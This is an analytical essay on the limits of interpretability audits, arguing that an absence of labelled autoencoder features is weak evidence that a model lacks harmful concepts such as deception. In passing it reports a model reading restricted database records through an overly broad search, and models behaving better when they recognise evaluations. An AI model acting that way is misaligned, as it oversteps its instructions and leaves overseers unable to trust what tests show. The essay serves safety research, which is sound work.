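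Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. Even under the strongest of these interventions, the model misbehaved less often than the earlier Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the artificial scenarios. Anthropic judged from these results and many behavioural tests that Sonnet 4.5 was very likely one of the most trustworthy models yet released.

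### When a search finds nothing

The claim that no feature for a harmful concept exists would be the most reassuring of the four, but label scores support it least:

| Inference | Support from a label score | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| No label names the concept, so no feature responds to it | Some, if good labels cover every feature | Run known examples and look for any feature that responds |
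| No feature responds to it, so the activations don't contain it | None | Train probes on several layers, and try other autoencoders |
| The activations don't contain it, so the model won't act on it | None | Behavioural tests under conditions that might trigger the act |

The first inference is weaker than it looks, because a search through enough features nearly always finds something. In the invented audit, a model with no deception features would still get about 1,000 deception labels. The model with ten real ones got 1,009, and random variation between such audits would be larger than that difference. To show that a model has no deception features, the auditor would have to check every feature labeled as deception and also rule out deception features among those with other labels.

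The second inference fails because an autoencoder can miss things the model represents. It may split a concept among several features, or a specialised feature may take over part of a broader one. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn against treating an inactive feature as a sign that the information is absent. In an artificial test they describe, with 128 known features, a TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of the features when it could use 20 at a time, but only 23.4% when it could use 50. Another method recovered 100% or 3.9%, depending on whether it covered the true range of feature frequencies.

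Bayes' rule shows how little a clean search may change. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model represents some harmful concept. If it does, the autoencoder has a 50% chance of giving it a feature, and that feature has a 90% chance of getting the right label. Even if false matches never occur, a search that finds nothing lowers the 20% only to 12%:

0.20 × 0.55 / (0.20 × 0.55 + 0.80) = 0.12

If the autoencoder recovers 8% of such concepts, similar to the worst results in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial experiment, the chance falls only to 19%.

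A laboratory can measure the detection rate by training a copy of the model to have a known harmful behaviour and asking auditors who don't know about it to look for problems. If they usually find the planted behaviour, then finding nothing in the original model is better evidence that nothing is there, at least for behaviours of that kind.

Some published assessments include inferences from the absence of active features. In another Mythos Preview episode, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, but it ran an overly broad search that returned the answer to its task. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, which Anthropic took to suggest that the breadth was an accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared, so at least some relevant features existed and worked in this context. That makes their earlier inactivity more informative,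 but the search could still have involved a different feature, or something the autoencoder had not found.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a review that used free-text descriptions of activations instead of labelled features. The team reviewed transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model, and found no sign of significant misalignment. A review of flagged transcripts provides little evidence about hidden problems in transcripts that looked normal. The card also reports that monitoring found no overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception, but drawing a conclusion about the model from this requires knowing how often the monitoring would have caught such behaviour.

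Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does make a claim of absence, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in its models. It supports this with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the models' training, and the alignment assessment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is reasonable as long as they don't share a weakness. One possible shared weakness, which Anthropic lists as a limitation, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

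### Leads or evidence?

All of these cases come from one company assessing its own models, and its practice is fairly consistent. Researchers use labels to find features and transcripts to examine, and other evidence supports most of the conclusions. The argument for this practice is that nobody can run every intervention on every feature, so researchers need some way to choose. In the Sonnet 4.5 study, the labels helped the team identify the features it then inhibited.

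Behavioural tests can't simply replace evidence from inside the model, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that text descriptions of Claude's activations indicated awareness of being evaluated on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. If those descriptions are right, Claude's behaviour on the benchmark may be a poor guide to its behaviour in use, and its answers alone would not show this.

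On the stricter view, only causal or behavioural tests should count towards a safety claim. Joshi and colleagues provide much of the argument for this view, although they accept label scores as evidence for modest claims. They cite the high label scores of random networks, as well as accurate probes whose directions don't reliably change behaviour when used for steering. A vivid label such as "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" can also lead people to believe far more than the evidence supports.

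Anthropic reported that 43% of test transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, a score meant to show that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice. cheema (2026) objects in the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. A language model assigned the scores after reading descriptions of the activations. Even if it read them correctly, only an intervention could show whether the choices would have been different without the awareness.

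The stricter view is right about claims of cause and control. It still allows monitors to use features that have no effect on the model, provided those features catch real cases in a fair behavioural test. It is too strict about the search for problems, because a false lead wastes only the time someone spends checking it. A search that finds nothing is more dangerous, because it gives nobody a reason to check further. Labels can therefore be very useful for deciding where to look, but they provide very little support for a decision to stop looking.
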